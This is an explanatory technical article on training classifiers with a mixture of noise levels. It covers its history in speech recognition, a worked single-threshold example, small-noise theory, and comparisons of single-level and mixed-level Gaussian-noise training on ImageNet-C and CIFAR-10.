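# Training classifiers on a mixture of noise levels: when it helps at noise levels not seen in training

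## What mixed-noise training is and how it is compared with training at one level

Mixed-noise training means training one classifier on examples with different amounts of noise, to help it work across a range of noise levels. The simpler alternative is to train at a single level. Classifiers often do well at the noise level they were trained on and much worse at others. Engineers have used mixed-noise training to address this problem with speech, photographs, radio signals, whale calls and astronomical data. It usually improves accuracy at some noise levels but can reduce it at others. Published comparisons differ on the size of both effects, partly because they do not all compare the same things.

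### Noise and its level

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a second of sound "go" or "no". Training adjusts the program's internal numbers using examples whose correct classes, called labels, are already known. Its accuracy is the share of a separate set of test examples that it classifies correctly. Most classifiers today are neural networks, but the early speech recognisers were a different kind of statistical model.

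Noise here means a disturbance of the input, like grain in a photograph or hiss on a recording. The label stays correct. (Wrong labels, or "label noise", are a separate problem with a separate literature.) Noise type is the kind of disturbance, for instance Gaussian noise or the babble of a crowd, and noise level is its strength. For Gaussian noise the recipe is

x' = x + σε

where x is the clean input as a list of numbers, ε is a list of the same length drawn at random from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and σ, sigma, is the noise level. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, about two thirds of the pixels move by less than 0.1.

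People who work with sound and radio usually state the level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR in dB = 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

Power is the average of the squared values, which for this Gaussian noise is σ². If the signal has power 1, noise with σ = 0.1 has power 0.01, so the ratio of signal power to noise power is 100 and the SNR is 20 dB. At σ = 0.5 the ratio is 4 and the SNR is about 6 dB. At σ = 1 the signal and noise have equal power, and the SNR is 0 dB. Conversely, an SNR of 10 dB requires a noise power of 0.1, so σ is about 0.32. A higher SNR means less noise, and each doubling of σ lowers the SNR by about 6 dB.

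The same σ gives different SNRs for inputs of different power, so a data set with one fixed σ can span a wide range of SNRs. For example, a faint signal with power 0.04 has an SNR of 6 dB when σ is 0.1. Laboratories also measure power differently, so the same SNR may not be equally hard in two experiments. Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, passes both speech and noise through a telephone-band filter before taking the ratio.

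Speech at 30 dB sounds free of noise, according to *Environmental robustness*, a university lecture on speech recognition (Renals, 2009). The lecture reproduces a table for a spoken-digit recogniser trained only on clean speech. The recogniser gets 99.6% of words right on inputs with no added noise (its clean accuracy). With mild noise, at 20 dB, this falls to 94.6%, then to 66.0% at 10 dB and 15.4% at 0 dB.

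### Training at one level and at several

That digit recogniser is a case of clean training. In single-level training, every noisy example has the same noise level. If the test also uses that level, this is called matched training. In their survey *Speech Recognition in Noisy Environments*, Gong and Treurniet (1993) report the usual finding that a recogniser trained at one SNR tends to do poorly at another, even when the test speech is less noisy than the training speech.

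Matched training removes that mismatch, and Gong and Treurniet note that many researchers judge other methods against its score. In practice, though, it requires knowing the noise level in advance, and Renals notes that test conditions are nearly always partly unknown. One solution is to train several networks, each for one level or a narrow band of levels, and choose among them by estimating the noise on each input.

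Mixed-noise training trains a single network on examples with different noise levels. Each clean example is assigned a randomly drawn noise level, and noise is added at that level while the label stays the same. The level distribution is the share of examples at each level. Tang, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation*, describe the general form: a random generator turns each labelled pair (x, y) into a new pair (x̂, y), and training uses the original and new pairs together. Keeping the label is reasonable as long as some trace of the signal survives, but at extreme levels the training set will contain examples that are pure noise and still have their original labels.

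Hirsch's recipe for speech uses recorded noise instead of Gaussian noise. For each utterance, the software takes a random segment of the same length from a long noise recording, measures the energy of both, scales the noise to reach the wanted SNR and adds it to the speech. The speech normally keeps its original volume. The mixed set has 7,138 utterances. A quarter get no added noise, and the rest get one of six noise types (car, crowd, restaurant, street, airport or train station) at an SNR drawn evenly from 10 to 20 dB.

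A network trained on several noise levels may have to compromise between them, because the best decision rule changes with the noise level. Renals lists a similar drawback for speech models, whose components become less discriminative when the training data are more varied.

### Where the practice came from

The idea goes back to speech recognition in the 1980s, where it was called multi-style training. Richard Lippmann, Edward Martin and Douglas Paul of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described it in *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a DARPA-sponsored workshop. They wanted a recogniser that would work for people under stress or in loud noise, without having to record training speech in those conditions. Nine talkers said 35 aircraft words in various styles. One version of the recogniser learned each word from five normal recordings. The other also had five recordings per word, but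 one each of normal, fast, clear, loud and question-like speech.

On those five styles, the average error rate fell from 18.4% to 4.6%. On a second group of tests, which covered normal speech and six conditions absent from the varied training set, it fell from 20.7% to 9.8%. The varied set reduced errors even on normal speech. The paper's explanation is that normal speech changes from day to day. Five normal recordings from one day did not capture all of that variation. The two versions did about equally well on recordings from the first session, but the varied one did better on sessions over the following weeks.

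This experiment, though, mixed talking styles rather than noise levels. One test condition did involve noise, but the talkers heard it through earphones, so it made them speak louder and often more clearly (the Lombard effect) but was largely absent from the recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* (Weinstein, Paul and Lippmann, 1990) describes an experiment that comes closer to mixing noise levels. One talker in a pilot's mask and helmet spoke 25 words in quiet and then in simulated F-16 cockpit noise at three levels. A recogniser trained on normal speech degraded severely as the noise rose, while one trained on speech from several of the noise conditions still performed well. But the mask microphone kept out most of the noise. Even in the loudest condition the SNR was 23 dB, and after listening to the recordings the researchers attributed the errors to the changed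 voice rather than the added noise.

By the time of Renals's lecture, multi-style training meant training on a variety of noise conditions, made by mixing recorded noise into clean speech at any desired SNR. The method was easy to adapt to noise, but the 1980s evidence gives weaker support for this use, because a louder voice and a noisier recording are different problems.

### Reading a train-test matrix

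A comparison fits naturally in a train-test matrix, a table of scores with one row for each training condition and one column for each test level. The example below is invented, with accuracies in percent.

| Training set | Test at σ = 0.2 | Test at σ = 0.4 | Test at σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 only | 94 | 78 | 41 |
| σ = 0.6 only | 83 | 85 | 66 |
| Half σ = 0.2, half σ = 0.6 | 92 | 86 | 62 |

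The 94 in the top left corner is a matched score. Matched scores for the other two columns would require training two more networks, one at noise level 0.4 and one at 0.8.

The bottom row contains the three kinds of test that matter for mixed-noise training. The mixed network was trained at σ = 0.2 but not at 0.4 or 0.8. The level 0.4 lies between two trained levels, so the network has had examples on either side. Since 0.8 is above every trained level, good performance there would mean that something learned at lower noise extends to higher noise. A network can easily succeed at the first kind of unseen level and fail at the second, yet the phrase "generalises to unseen noise levels" covers both. How a level is classified also depends on the row, since 0.4 is an in-between level for the mixed network but simply a quieter one for the network trained at 0.6.

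Many experiments don't separate these categories. Hirsch's training SNRs cover the range from 10 to 20 dB continuously, so there are no untrained levels within it. The noisy test sets draw evenly from 5 to 15 dB, so about half of each set is inside the trained range and half is noisier than anything in training, and a single score covers both halves.

### Choices that can decide the comparison

Two careful groups can run what looks like the same comparison and reach opposite results. The following choices seem to matter most.

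- The size of the training sets. In an equal-budget comparison the single-level and mixed sets have the same number of examples, so that with five levels each level gets a fifth of them. The Lincoln experiment in the DARPA proceedings did this, with five recordings per word on each side. The other approach is to give every level a full set, which makes the mixed set five times as large. Tang and colleagues provide a real case, with microphones in place of noise levels. Their recogniser trained on headset recordings made 27.4% word errors on headset speech and 70.3% on speech from a distant microphone. Training on distant recordings gave 39.2% and 46.6%. Training on both gave 27.2% and 45.3%, slightly better than either specialist on its own ground. But the combined set held both recordings of the same meetings, about twice the data, so the table cannot separate the benefit of variety from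 the benefit of quantity.

- Fresh or fixed noise. Training normally passes over the data many times. With fixed noise, the noisy versions stay the same on every pass, and a large network can start to fit the particular noise samples. With fresh noise, the computer draws new noise each time. Suppose there are 10,000 photographs, five levels and 100 passes. Fixed noise leaves each photograph at one level throughout, 2,000 per level. Fresh noise and fresh levels give each photograph about 20 different noisy versions at every level. Both sets have "10,000 examples".

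- The share of clean examples, and the level distribution generally. Hirsch leaves a quarter of the mixed set without added noise, which should protect clean accuracy, and a set with no clean examples might look worse on that column for this reason alone. Even "equal shares" is ambiguous. For a signal of power 1, the range from σ = 0.1 to σ = 1 is the range from 20 to 0 dB. Equal shares per decibel put half of the examples below σ = 0.32, and equal shares per unit of σ put only about a quarter there.

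- Anything else that differs between the sets. Hirsch uses equal numbers of utterances for clean and mixed training, but half of the mixed utterances come from a second microphone. A better score for the mixed set could reflect the noise, the microphones, or both.

- The rival. In the invented matrix the mixed network averages 80% over the three columns. The two single-level networks average 71% and 78%, so mixing wins by 5.5 points against the average single level and by 2 against the best one. Against the better single-level score in each column (94, 85 and 66, an average of 81.7%) it loses. The average single level is a fair rival for somebody who has to pick a level blindly. Somebody who can tune the level will care about the best one, provided the tuning does not use the test scores themselves.

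- The averaging of test levels. Without the σ = 0.2 column, the network trained at 0.6 averages 75.5% and the mixed one 74%, and the winner changes. The digit recogniser from Renals shows how far such choices can move a real score. The customary average for that test runs from 0 to 20 dB, leaving out clean speech and the hardest level, −5 dB, and comes to 58.3% of words correct. An average over only 10, 15 and 20 dB would be 82%, and one over 0, 5 and 10 dB would be 40%, for the same recogniser and the same recordings.

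## A worked example: one decision threshold at three noise levels

This example has a single input number, so its error rates, which serve as the scores, can be computed exactly. Class A sits at 0, class B sits at +2 or −2 with equal chance, and the two classes are equally common. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts the number to x. The classifier uses only x, answering B if |x| exceeds a threshold t and A otherwise. "Training" here means choosing the t with the lowest expected error on the training noise levels, as if there were unlimited data, so the results don't depend on which samples are drawn or on how well a network learns.

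### The best threshold at one level

When the classes are equally common, the best guess is the class under which the observed x is more probable. Leaving out a factor that both classes share, the probability density of x is

class A: exp(−x²/2σ²)

class B: ½ exp(−(x − 2)²/2σ²) + ½ exp(−(x + 2)²/2σ²)

Expanding the squares and dividing B by A gives the ratio

exp(−2/σ²) · cosh(2x/σ²)

where cosh(z) is the average of eᶻ and e⁻ᶻ. The ratio grows steadily with |x|, so at any one noise level no rule can do better than a single threshold on |x|. The threshold lies where the ratio equals 1:

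t = (σ²/2) · arccosh(exp(2/σ²))

This gives t = 1.09 at σ = 0.5, 1.34 at σ = 1 and 2.17 at σ = 2. With almost no noise, t is close to 1, the midpoint between 0 and 2. It moves outward as the noise grows because class B's probability is split between two places and class A's is all in one. This makes class A the better guess at x = 1. At very high noise, the classes differ mainly in how widely they spread, and t is close to σ.

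The classifier gets a class A input wrong when the noise carries it beyond t on either side, and a class B input wrong when it lands between −t and t. The expected error is therefore

error = Q(t/σ) + ½ [Q((2 − t)/σ) − Q((2 + t)/σ)]

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds z. For example, with the threshold 1.09 and test noise σ = 1, the classifier is wrong on 27.7% of class A and 18.0% of class B, or 22.8% overall.

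### Training at 0.5, at 2 and on both

Now suppose half of the training examples have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2. The threshold with the lowest average error on this mix is 1.17. In the first three rows of this train-test matrix, the training data doesn't include σ = 1. The last row gives the best possible score in each column, each with a different threshold.

| Training set | Threshold | Error at σ = 0.5 | Error at σ = 1 | Error at σ = 2 | Average |
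|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 only | 1.09 | 3.2% | 22.8% | 42.5% | 22.8% |
| σ = 2 only | 2.17 | 31.7% | 29.9% | 39.7% | 33.7% |
| Half σ = 0.5, half σ = 2 | 1.17 | 3.4% | 22.2% | 42.1% | 22.6% |
| Matched training | 1.09, 1.34, 2.17 | 3.2% | 21.7% | 39.7% | 21.5% |

At the unseen noise level, the classifier trained on the mixture scores higher than one trained on either single level, and comes within about half a point of the best possible score. At each noise level in the mixture, it scores lower than the classifier trained on that level alone, by 0.2 points at σ = 0.5 and 2.4 points at σ = 2.

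The mixed threshold is much closer to 1.09 than to 2.17, even though half of the examples have the higher noise. Moving the threshold from 1.09 to 2.17 would add 28.5 points of error at σ = 0.5, because 2.17 is beyond the centre of class B and most of that class would be misclassified. The same move reduces error by only 2.8 points at σ = 2, where even the best rule is wrong about 40% of the time, so the very noisy examples have little influence on the mixed threshold. Even with nine tenths of the examples at σ = 2, the best threshold is only 1.56, and the errors at the three noise levels are 9.6%, 22.4% and 40.5%.

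On average, the mix beats training at σ = 0.5 by about a quarter of a point, a difference that would be hard to detect in most experiments. It beats the average of the two single levels by almost six points. It doesn't beat a tuned single level. Training only at σ = 0.70 also gives a threshold of 1.17, and therefore the same error as the mix at every test level, while training only at about σ = 0.8 averages 22.5% error, slightly better than the mix. A single level can match the mix because the threshold t is the only adjustable number in this problem, and for any mix of the two levels, some single level between 0.5 and 2 gives the same t.

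The good result at σ = 1 also depends on that level lying between the trained ones. At σ = 4, outside that range, the classifier trained on the mix has an error of 48.7%, the one trained only at σ = 2 has 47.8%, and the lowest possible error is 47.1%. The differences are small because all three are close to guessing, but training only at σ = 2 now works better than training on the mix.

### Classes for which one threshold is best at every level

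Put class A at −2 and class B at +2, and the compromise goes away. The ratio of the two densities becomes exp(4x/σ²), which equals 1 at x = 0 whatever σ is. The best threshold on x is 0 at every level, with errors of 0.003%, 2.3% and 15.9% at σ = 0.5, 1 and 2. Training at any level, or on any mix, leads to the same rule and the same scores. (With limited data the training level could still matter, because it affects how precisely training locates the 0.)

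So noise can make a problem harder without changing the best answer to any particular input. Mixing noise levels involves a compromise only when the best answer changes too. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* for classifiers trained on pooled data from several conditions, and noise levels can be treated as conditions. A pooled classifier can do no better than the best rule for the average condition. Knowing the condition lowers the minimum error if the best answer to the same input differs between conditions, but not if one rule is best in all of them.

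Their theorem also bounds how much knowing the condition can reduce the error. The reduction is at most the share of inputs on which the pooled rule and the informed rule disagree. It is at least that share after weighting each input by the informed rule's margin, meaning the probability of its top class minus that of the runner-up. With two classes, the reduction equals this weighted share. In the threshold problem with the equal mix, the two rules disagree on 13.5% of inputs, but knowing σ lowers the error by only 1.3 points, from 22.7% to 21.4%, because the margin is small on most of those inputs.

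The gain varies widely in real data. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people disagreed about the sentiment of sentences, and giving the network a profile of the person judging raised its accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. In another, models named objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A description of the style raised a small model's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% but left a large model's unchanged at 98.6%. Because one rule suits all four styles, Zhu and colleagues attribute the small model's gain to its limited flexibility.

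### Inputs that carry information about their own noise level

Nobody tells the mixed classifier what σ is, but x itself may be a clue. If y is the class, the laws of probability give

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, σ) p(σ | x) dσ

The term p(y | x, σ) is what a classifier would output if it were given the noise level. The term p(σ | x) is the probability of each noise level after observing x, and it depends on the distribution of levels used in training. The best mixed classifier averages p(y | x, σ) over the noise levels, weighting each level by p(σ | x).

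At x = 1.5 in the threshold problem, class B has a probability of 96% if σ is 0.5 but only 44% if σ is 2, where A is the better guess. The value 1.5 is about equally likely at both noise levels, which get weights of 48% and 52%, so the average probability of B is 69% and the mixed rule answers B. When σ is 2, that answer is wrong 56% of the time. The classifier has to compromise because a single number contains so little information about σ.

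Suppose that the input also has n coordinates containing nothing but noise at the same level. The square of each one averages σ², with a standard deviation of √2 σ². The mean of n squares therefore has a relative error of √(2/n). Taking the square root to get σ halves the relative error, to about

1/√(2n)

With n = 100 extra coordinates, the error in estimating σ is 7%. At σ = 1, an error of that size moves the threshold from 1.34 to 1.39 and adds less than 0.05 points to the error rate. A flexible network could estimate σ from the extra coordinates and apply a threshold near 1.09 to quiet inputs and one near 2.17 to noisy inputs. It would perform nearly as well as each specialist at that specialist's own noise level, so it would no longer have to compromise between the trained levels. The network can learn both thresholds from a mixture but not from any single-level training set, which lacks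 the information needed to learn both.

The same formula describes denoisers, networks that estimate the clean input instead of its class. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study image generators, which start from noise and remove it in many steps. These generators normally receive the noise level as an extra input. For one known clean image with d numbers, the paper derives a relative uncertainty in the noise level of 1/√(2d), the same result as above. For a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 numbers, this uncertainty is 0.6%. A simulation with 15,000 real images also produced narrow distributions over the noise level. Without the extra input, most of the generators tested became only modestly worse and some improved, but one variant failed completely.

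Photographs have no coordinates set aside for noise, but Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Noise* how other directions can serve the same purpose. If the clean inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input has numbers, then most directions away from the surface contain only noise, and its total size indicates σ. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, using artificial signals that varied in two dimensions. Their estimates of the noise level were widely scattered when the input also had two dimensions, but clustered tightly when it had many more.

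A large number of dimensions is not enough in itself, because variation in the signal can look like a change in the noise. A photograph of sand is a plausible case. Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, works out how accurately anyone could estimate the level from one input, even knowing the full distribution of clean signals. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the mean squared error in the worst case is

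1/d + k²/d²

where k measures the complexity of the signals. With d = 10,000 and a small k, the typical error is of the order of 1%. With k = 1,000 it is of the order of 10%, because the part due to the signals now dominates. (Low complexity is a sufficient condition here and not a necessary one. Shen also proves accurate estimation for a class of signals that can vary in every dimension, provided that their spread is limited.)

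These results describe the best possible rule, and there is some evidence that ordinary networks learn such rules for classification. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained small networks on a task very like the threshold problem. The two classes had the same centre but different spreads, so the best boundary depended on the noise. The input was the activity of 50 simulated neurons, and a stronger overall response meant a more reliable signal. The training examples were divided equally among six levels of reliability, and the only feedback was the correct class. The trained network came close to the best level-dependent rule. Orhan and Ma also trained networks at one level, more reliable than any of the six, and report that these networks still generalised well to all six. This is weaker evidence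 for photographs or recordings, because the task is very simple and the neurons' total activity directly indicates reliability.

Estimating the noise level can also increase errors at an unseen level. This happens if we add 100 noise-only coordinates to the threshold problem, train on σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 as before, and test at σ = 1. The best classifier for the training mix treats 0.5 and 2 as the only possible levels. Noise of size 1 in all 100 coordinates is improbable under both, but about e⁴⁹ times more probable under σ = 2. The classifier therefore applies the σ = 2 threshold of 2.17 and has an error rate of 29.9%, compared with 22.2% for the mixed classifier that had no information about the level. The classifier that estimates the level switches between the σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 thresholds at about σ = 0.86.

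A real network need not switch so abruptly. It might interpolate and use a threshold near the correct 1.34, but nothing in the training data favours that. Orhan and Ma likewise attribute success outside the training conditions partly to how a network's design makes it behave where it has no data. Training on a continuous range of levels from 0.5 to 2 would remove the problem, because the training set would then include levels close to σ = 1.

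### Small noise and the root-mean-square level

There is a different approximation for noise that is small enough to move the input only slightly. Let L(x) be the loss on a clean input x, meaning the quantity that training reduces. With noise σε added, a Taylor expansion gives

L(x + σε) ≈ L(x) + σ Σᵢ εᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ + (σ²/2) Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now average over the noise. Each εᵢ has mean 0, so the middle term disappears. The product εᵢεⱼ averages 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise, so only the second derivatives with i = j remain:

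average loss ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr H

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and its trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Adding noise has about the same effect as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the curvature of the loss.

For squared error, the trace combines the squared slopes of the network's output with a term that multiplies the output's curvature by its remaining error. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that the curvature term vanishes at the minimum, to this order of approximation, if the network is flexible enough and there is plenty of data. This leaves only a penalty on steep slopes, so training favours a function that changes slowly around the training examples. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gives a similar penalty with more weight on slopes where the output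 is close to 0 or 1.

Dropping the curvature part is open to dispute. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) notes that the argument for dropping it applies at the global minimum, and reports that this part can matter during training. Its experiments add noise to a network's weights instead of its inputs. The result for mixtures follows from the full trace, so it doesn't depend on dropping the curvature part.

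With several noise levels, the only change is to replace σ² by its average over the level distribution. A mixture should therefore act like single-level training at the root-mean-square level,

σ_rms = √(average of σ²)

Training on an equal mix of σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 should act like training at σ = 0.158 alone. A mix of half clean examples and half at σ = 0.2 should act like σ = 0.141. As long as the approximation holds, the distribution of noise levels matters only through this equivalent σ, so mixing has no advantage over a well-chosen single level.

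The small-noise approximation, which treats a mix of noise levels as equivalent to their root-mean-square, fails badly in the threshold problem. The root-mean-square of 0.5 and 2 is 1.46. Training at that level gives a threshold of 1.69 and 13.5% errors at σ = 0.5, whereas training on the mix gives a threshold of 1.17 and 3.4% errors. The approximation fails partly because the noise in this problem is comparable to the distance between the classes. It also relies on penalising a second derivative, which a count of errors doesn't have because it jumps at the threshold.

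Even with a smooth loss, the next term in the expansion involves σ⁴, and the root-mean-square level does not determine the average of σ⁴. In the half-clean mixture above, that average is twice what it is for training at σ = 0.141 alone. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the effect of noise without requiring it to be small. The network in effect learns a blurred target function, which is a moving average of the original weighted by the noise distribution. A mixture of low and high noise has a narrower peak and wider tails than a single Gaussian of the same variance, so it blurs the target differently.

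The averaging step also assumes many noise samples for each example, so with fixed noise the first-order term may stay far from zero.

For photographs and recordings, the number of inputs is probably the most important limitation. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 numbers. Noise of σ = 0.1 changes each one only a little, but the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. The expansion requires the loss to be close to quadratic over that distance. A flexible network can behave differently at a distance of 39 from the clean photographs than at 78, where the examples with σ = 0.2 lie, and then no single noise level is equivalent to the mixture.

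## Photographs with Gaussian noise: one tuned level against a set of levels

The small-noise argument implies that a mix of noise levels should do no better than one well-chosen level. It may not apply to photographs, where even weak noise moves the input a long way. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) tried both kinds of training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It concludes that one tuned level is enough and that a set of levels can even do harm. This seems roughly right for image damage in general, which was the paper's subject, but in its results the set did better on noise of varying strength.

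### The ImageNet experiment

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, by continuing its training with noise. Half of the photographs in every batch stayed clean, to protect clean accuracy, and the other half received Gaussian noise. In some runs, every noisy photograph had the same σ, which was one of nine values. In others, each noisy photograph got a σ drawn at random from 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the software clipped any that the noise pushed outside that range. Both kinds of run used the same photographs and the same share of noisy ones, so the comparison is equal-budget except that the number of passes over the data varied between 30 and 90.

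The test was ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made by damaging ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot (the grain of a dim exposure) and impulse (stray black, white or coloured pixels)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

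Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions, and the usual score is the average accuracy over all of them. The five severities of Gaussian noise have σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, the same values as the set of levels used in training.

The best single level was about 0.5. The table gives accuracies in percent. The noise column shows the average of the rounded scores that Rusak and colleagues list for each of the three noise corruptions.

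| Noise in fine-tuning | Clean photographs | 3 noise corruptions | 12 other corruptions | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 76.1 | 27 | 42.3 | 39.2 |
| σ from the set of five | 76.1 | 65 | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| σ = 0.5 only | 75.9 | 58 | 47.1 | 49.4 |

Either kind of noise raises the overall score by about 10 points and barely lowers clean accuracy. Rusak and colleagues concluded from these results that a set of levels is unnecessary if the single level is well chosen, and that using a set hurts performance on corruptions other than noise.

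The overall scores are too close to show which method is better. Each score comes from a single training run, and the noise level of 0.5 was chosen from nine because it scored best on the same benchmark used for the final comparison. The 1.9-point difference on the twelve other corruptions is more convincing, though it also comes from only one run per method.

### Noise and the other corruptions

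The near-tie in the last column comes from two opposite differences. The set of levels wins by about 7 points on the three noise corruptions, and the single level wins by about 2 points on the other twelve. These differences nearly cancel because the second group is four times as large. The set of levels would have won on a benchmark with more kinds of noise and fewer kinds of blur.

On Gaussian noise alone, the network trained on the set of levels scores 67%, and the one trained at the single level, σ = 0.5, scores 58%. This comparison favors the set, because its five levels are exactly the five test levels. The single-level network was trained on clean photographs and very noisy ones, and every Gaussian test level lies between the two. The 9-point difference therefore shows the benefit of training on the test levels, but not how well the set would do at levels it leaves out.

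In the published version of the paper, Rusak and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to each test photograph and raised its strength, measured as the length of the whole noise vector, until the network first made a mistake. The median length at that point was 39.0 for the original network, 74.8 for the one trained at σ = 0.5, and 130.1 for the one trained on the set of levels.

After clipping, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 135, and noise with σ = 0.38, the strongest level in the set, has a length of about 120. The network trained on the set therefore classified the median photograph correctly until the noise was somewhat stronger than any it was trained on. The network trained at σ = 0.5 had made a mistake on half of the photographs by the time the noise reached a length of about 75, or σ of about 0.2, far below the noise it was trained on.

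The clean half of every batch may explain that surprising second result. Because of it, "single-level" training here means training on two levels, 0 and 0.5, with nothing between them. The network may have failed between those levels, as the threshold classifier with 100 extra noise coordinates did. The search stops at the first mistake, so the network may well have recovered at higher noise, but the published numbers don't show whether it did.

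On the other twelve corruptions, the single level's advantage comes mostly from blur, where it averages 42.5% against 38.5% for the set, and from pixelation, where it scores 55% against 50%. The two score nearly the same on weather, and both are slightly worse than the original network on fog. A plausible explanation is that strong noise hides fine detail, so a network trained on it has to rely on larger shapes, which also survive blurring, while weak noise leaves much of the detail usable. Rusak and colleagues similarly explain that a best level exists because the noisy photographs differ too little from clean ones if σ is too small, and the network overfits to that particular noise if σ is too large.

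### Mixing levels or weakening the noise

If strong noise helps against blur, the comparison has a serious confound. The best single level, 0.5, is above every level in the set, whose root-mean-square is only 0.23. The network that used the set was therefore trained with noise that was both varied and much weaker, and either difference could explain its lower score on blur.

The published version partly separates them. Its plot includes two wider sets, one that adds 0.5 to the original five levels and one that adds both 0.5 and 0.6. Rusak and colleagues chose the narrowest set as their best-performing mix, so including the stronger levels evidently did not produce a better network overall. This weakens the objection that the set lost because its highest noise level was too low.

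Widening the set doesn't remove the objection, because a wider set is still mostly weak noise. With six levels drawn equally often, only a sixth of the noisy photographs get σ = 0.5. That is about 8% of all photographs, compared with half in the single-level run. The widest set has a root-mean-square of 0.35, and none of the three sets is centred on 0.5. A cleaner test would compare σ = 0.5 with a narrow spread around it, say 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the original set with a single level near 0.23. If the narrow spread did as well as σ = 0.5 alone on blur, the apparent harm from mixing would be due to weak noise.

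The difference between 67% and 58% is a good reason to train on the set of levels when photographs have unknown amounts of sensor noise. If they might be blurred, pixelated or noisy, the single strong level is at least as good and simpler to use.

### Drawing the level from zero to a cap

A year earlier, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had used a broader mix and found a smaller gain. They trained another image network, Inception v3, from scratch. They added fresh noise to every photograph on every pass, with σ drawn evenly between 0 and a cap, usually 0.4. They kept no part of the batch clean, but with a cap of 0.4, a tenth of the draws fall below 0.04 and leave the photograph nearly clean. On the ImageNet-C files, average accuracy excluding the Gaussian corruption rose from 38.8% to 42.7%.

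A good part of that disappointing result comes from the files. The distributors of ImageNet-C saved the damaged photographs as JPEGs, which slightly alters the noise. When Ford and colleagues instead applied the corruptions in memory, with no compression afterwards, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. (This average covers 11 corruptions, because software problems kept them from running three of the others and they again left out Gaussian noise.) The effect on Gaussian noise itself was much larger:

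| Gaussian noise, average of five severities | Trained without noise | Trained with σ from 0 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied in memory | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Saved as JPEG | 36.6% | 40.3% |

At the highest severity, the same network correctly classified 57% of the images in memory and 10% of the compressed files, though a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Training on a range of noise levels adds 27 points of accuracy on the images in memory, but somebody who tested only on the compressed files would conclude that it barely helps against noise.

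Rusak and colleagues also tested on the compressed files, but their networks did not have this problem. For a direct comparison, they fine-tuned an Inception v3 on batches in which half the images were clean and half had Gaussian noise at σ = 0.4. Its accuracy on compressed Gaussian noise rose from 42.0% to 60.8%. Across the 14 other corruptions, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 48.7%, a gain of 7 points compared with 4 for Ford and colleagues. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%, whereas in the earlier experiment it fell from 75.9% to 74.2%.

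The two recipes differ in at least three ways: the starting network, the clean half of the batch, and the choice of one level or a range. Neither paper changes these one at a time, so the gap can't be attributed to mixed levels alone. Rusak and colleagues report that training ResNet-50 from scratch with noise gave worse results than fine-tuning, so the starting point probably explains some of the gap. There is also reason to doubt that the range of levels caused the poor score on compressed noise, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the networks differ. Drawing σ evenly from 0 to 0.4 gives a root-mean-square of 0.23, the same as the set of five levels, and the ResNet-50 trained on that set scored well on the same compressed files, at 67%.

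Ford and colleagues also varied the cap and found that accuracy on clean photographs fell as the range widened. It was 75.9% without noise, 75.5% with a cap of 0.1, 74.2% with 0.4 and 72.4% with 0.8. With the widest range, accuracy on the clean versions of the training photographs fell as well, from 91.5% to 84.6%, as one would expect if the network has to compromise or simply has more to learn.

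The right range of noise levels depends heavily on the pictures. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, each only 32 pixels wide and high. A network trained without noise averaged 76.3% accuracy on the corrupted test pictures. Training with noise levels up to 0.1 raised this to 81.2%, but training with levels up to 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%. The wider range was worse than the narrower one even on some of the noise corruptions, such as shot noise, where accuracy was 84.6% with the wider range and 91.8% with the narrower one.

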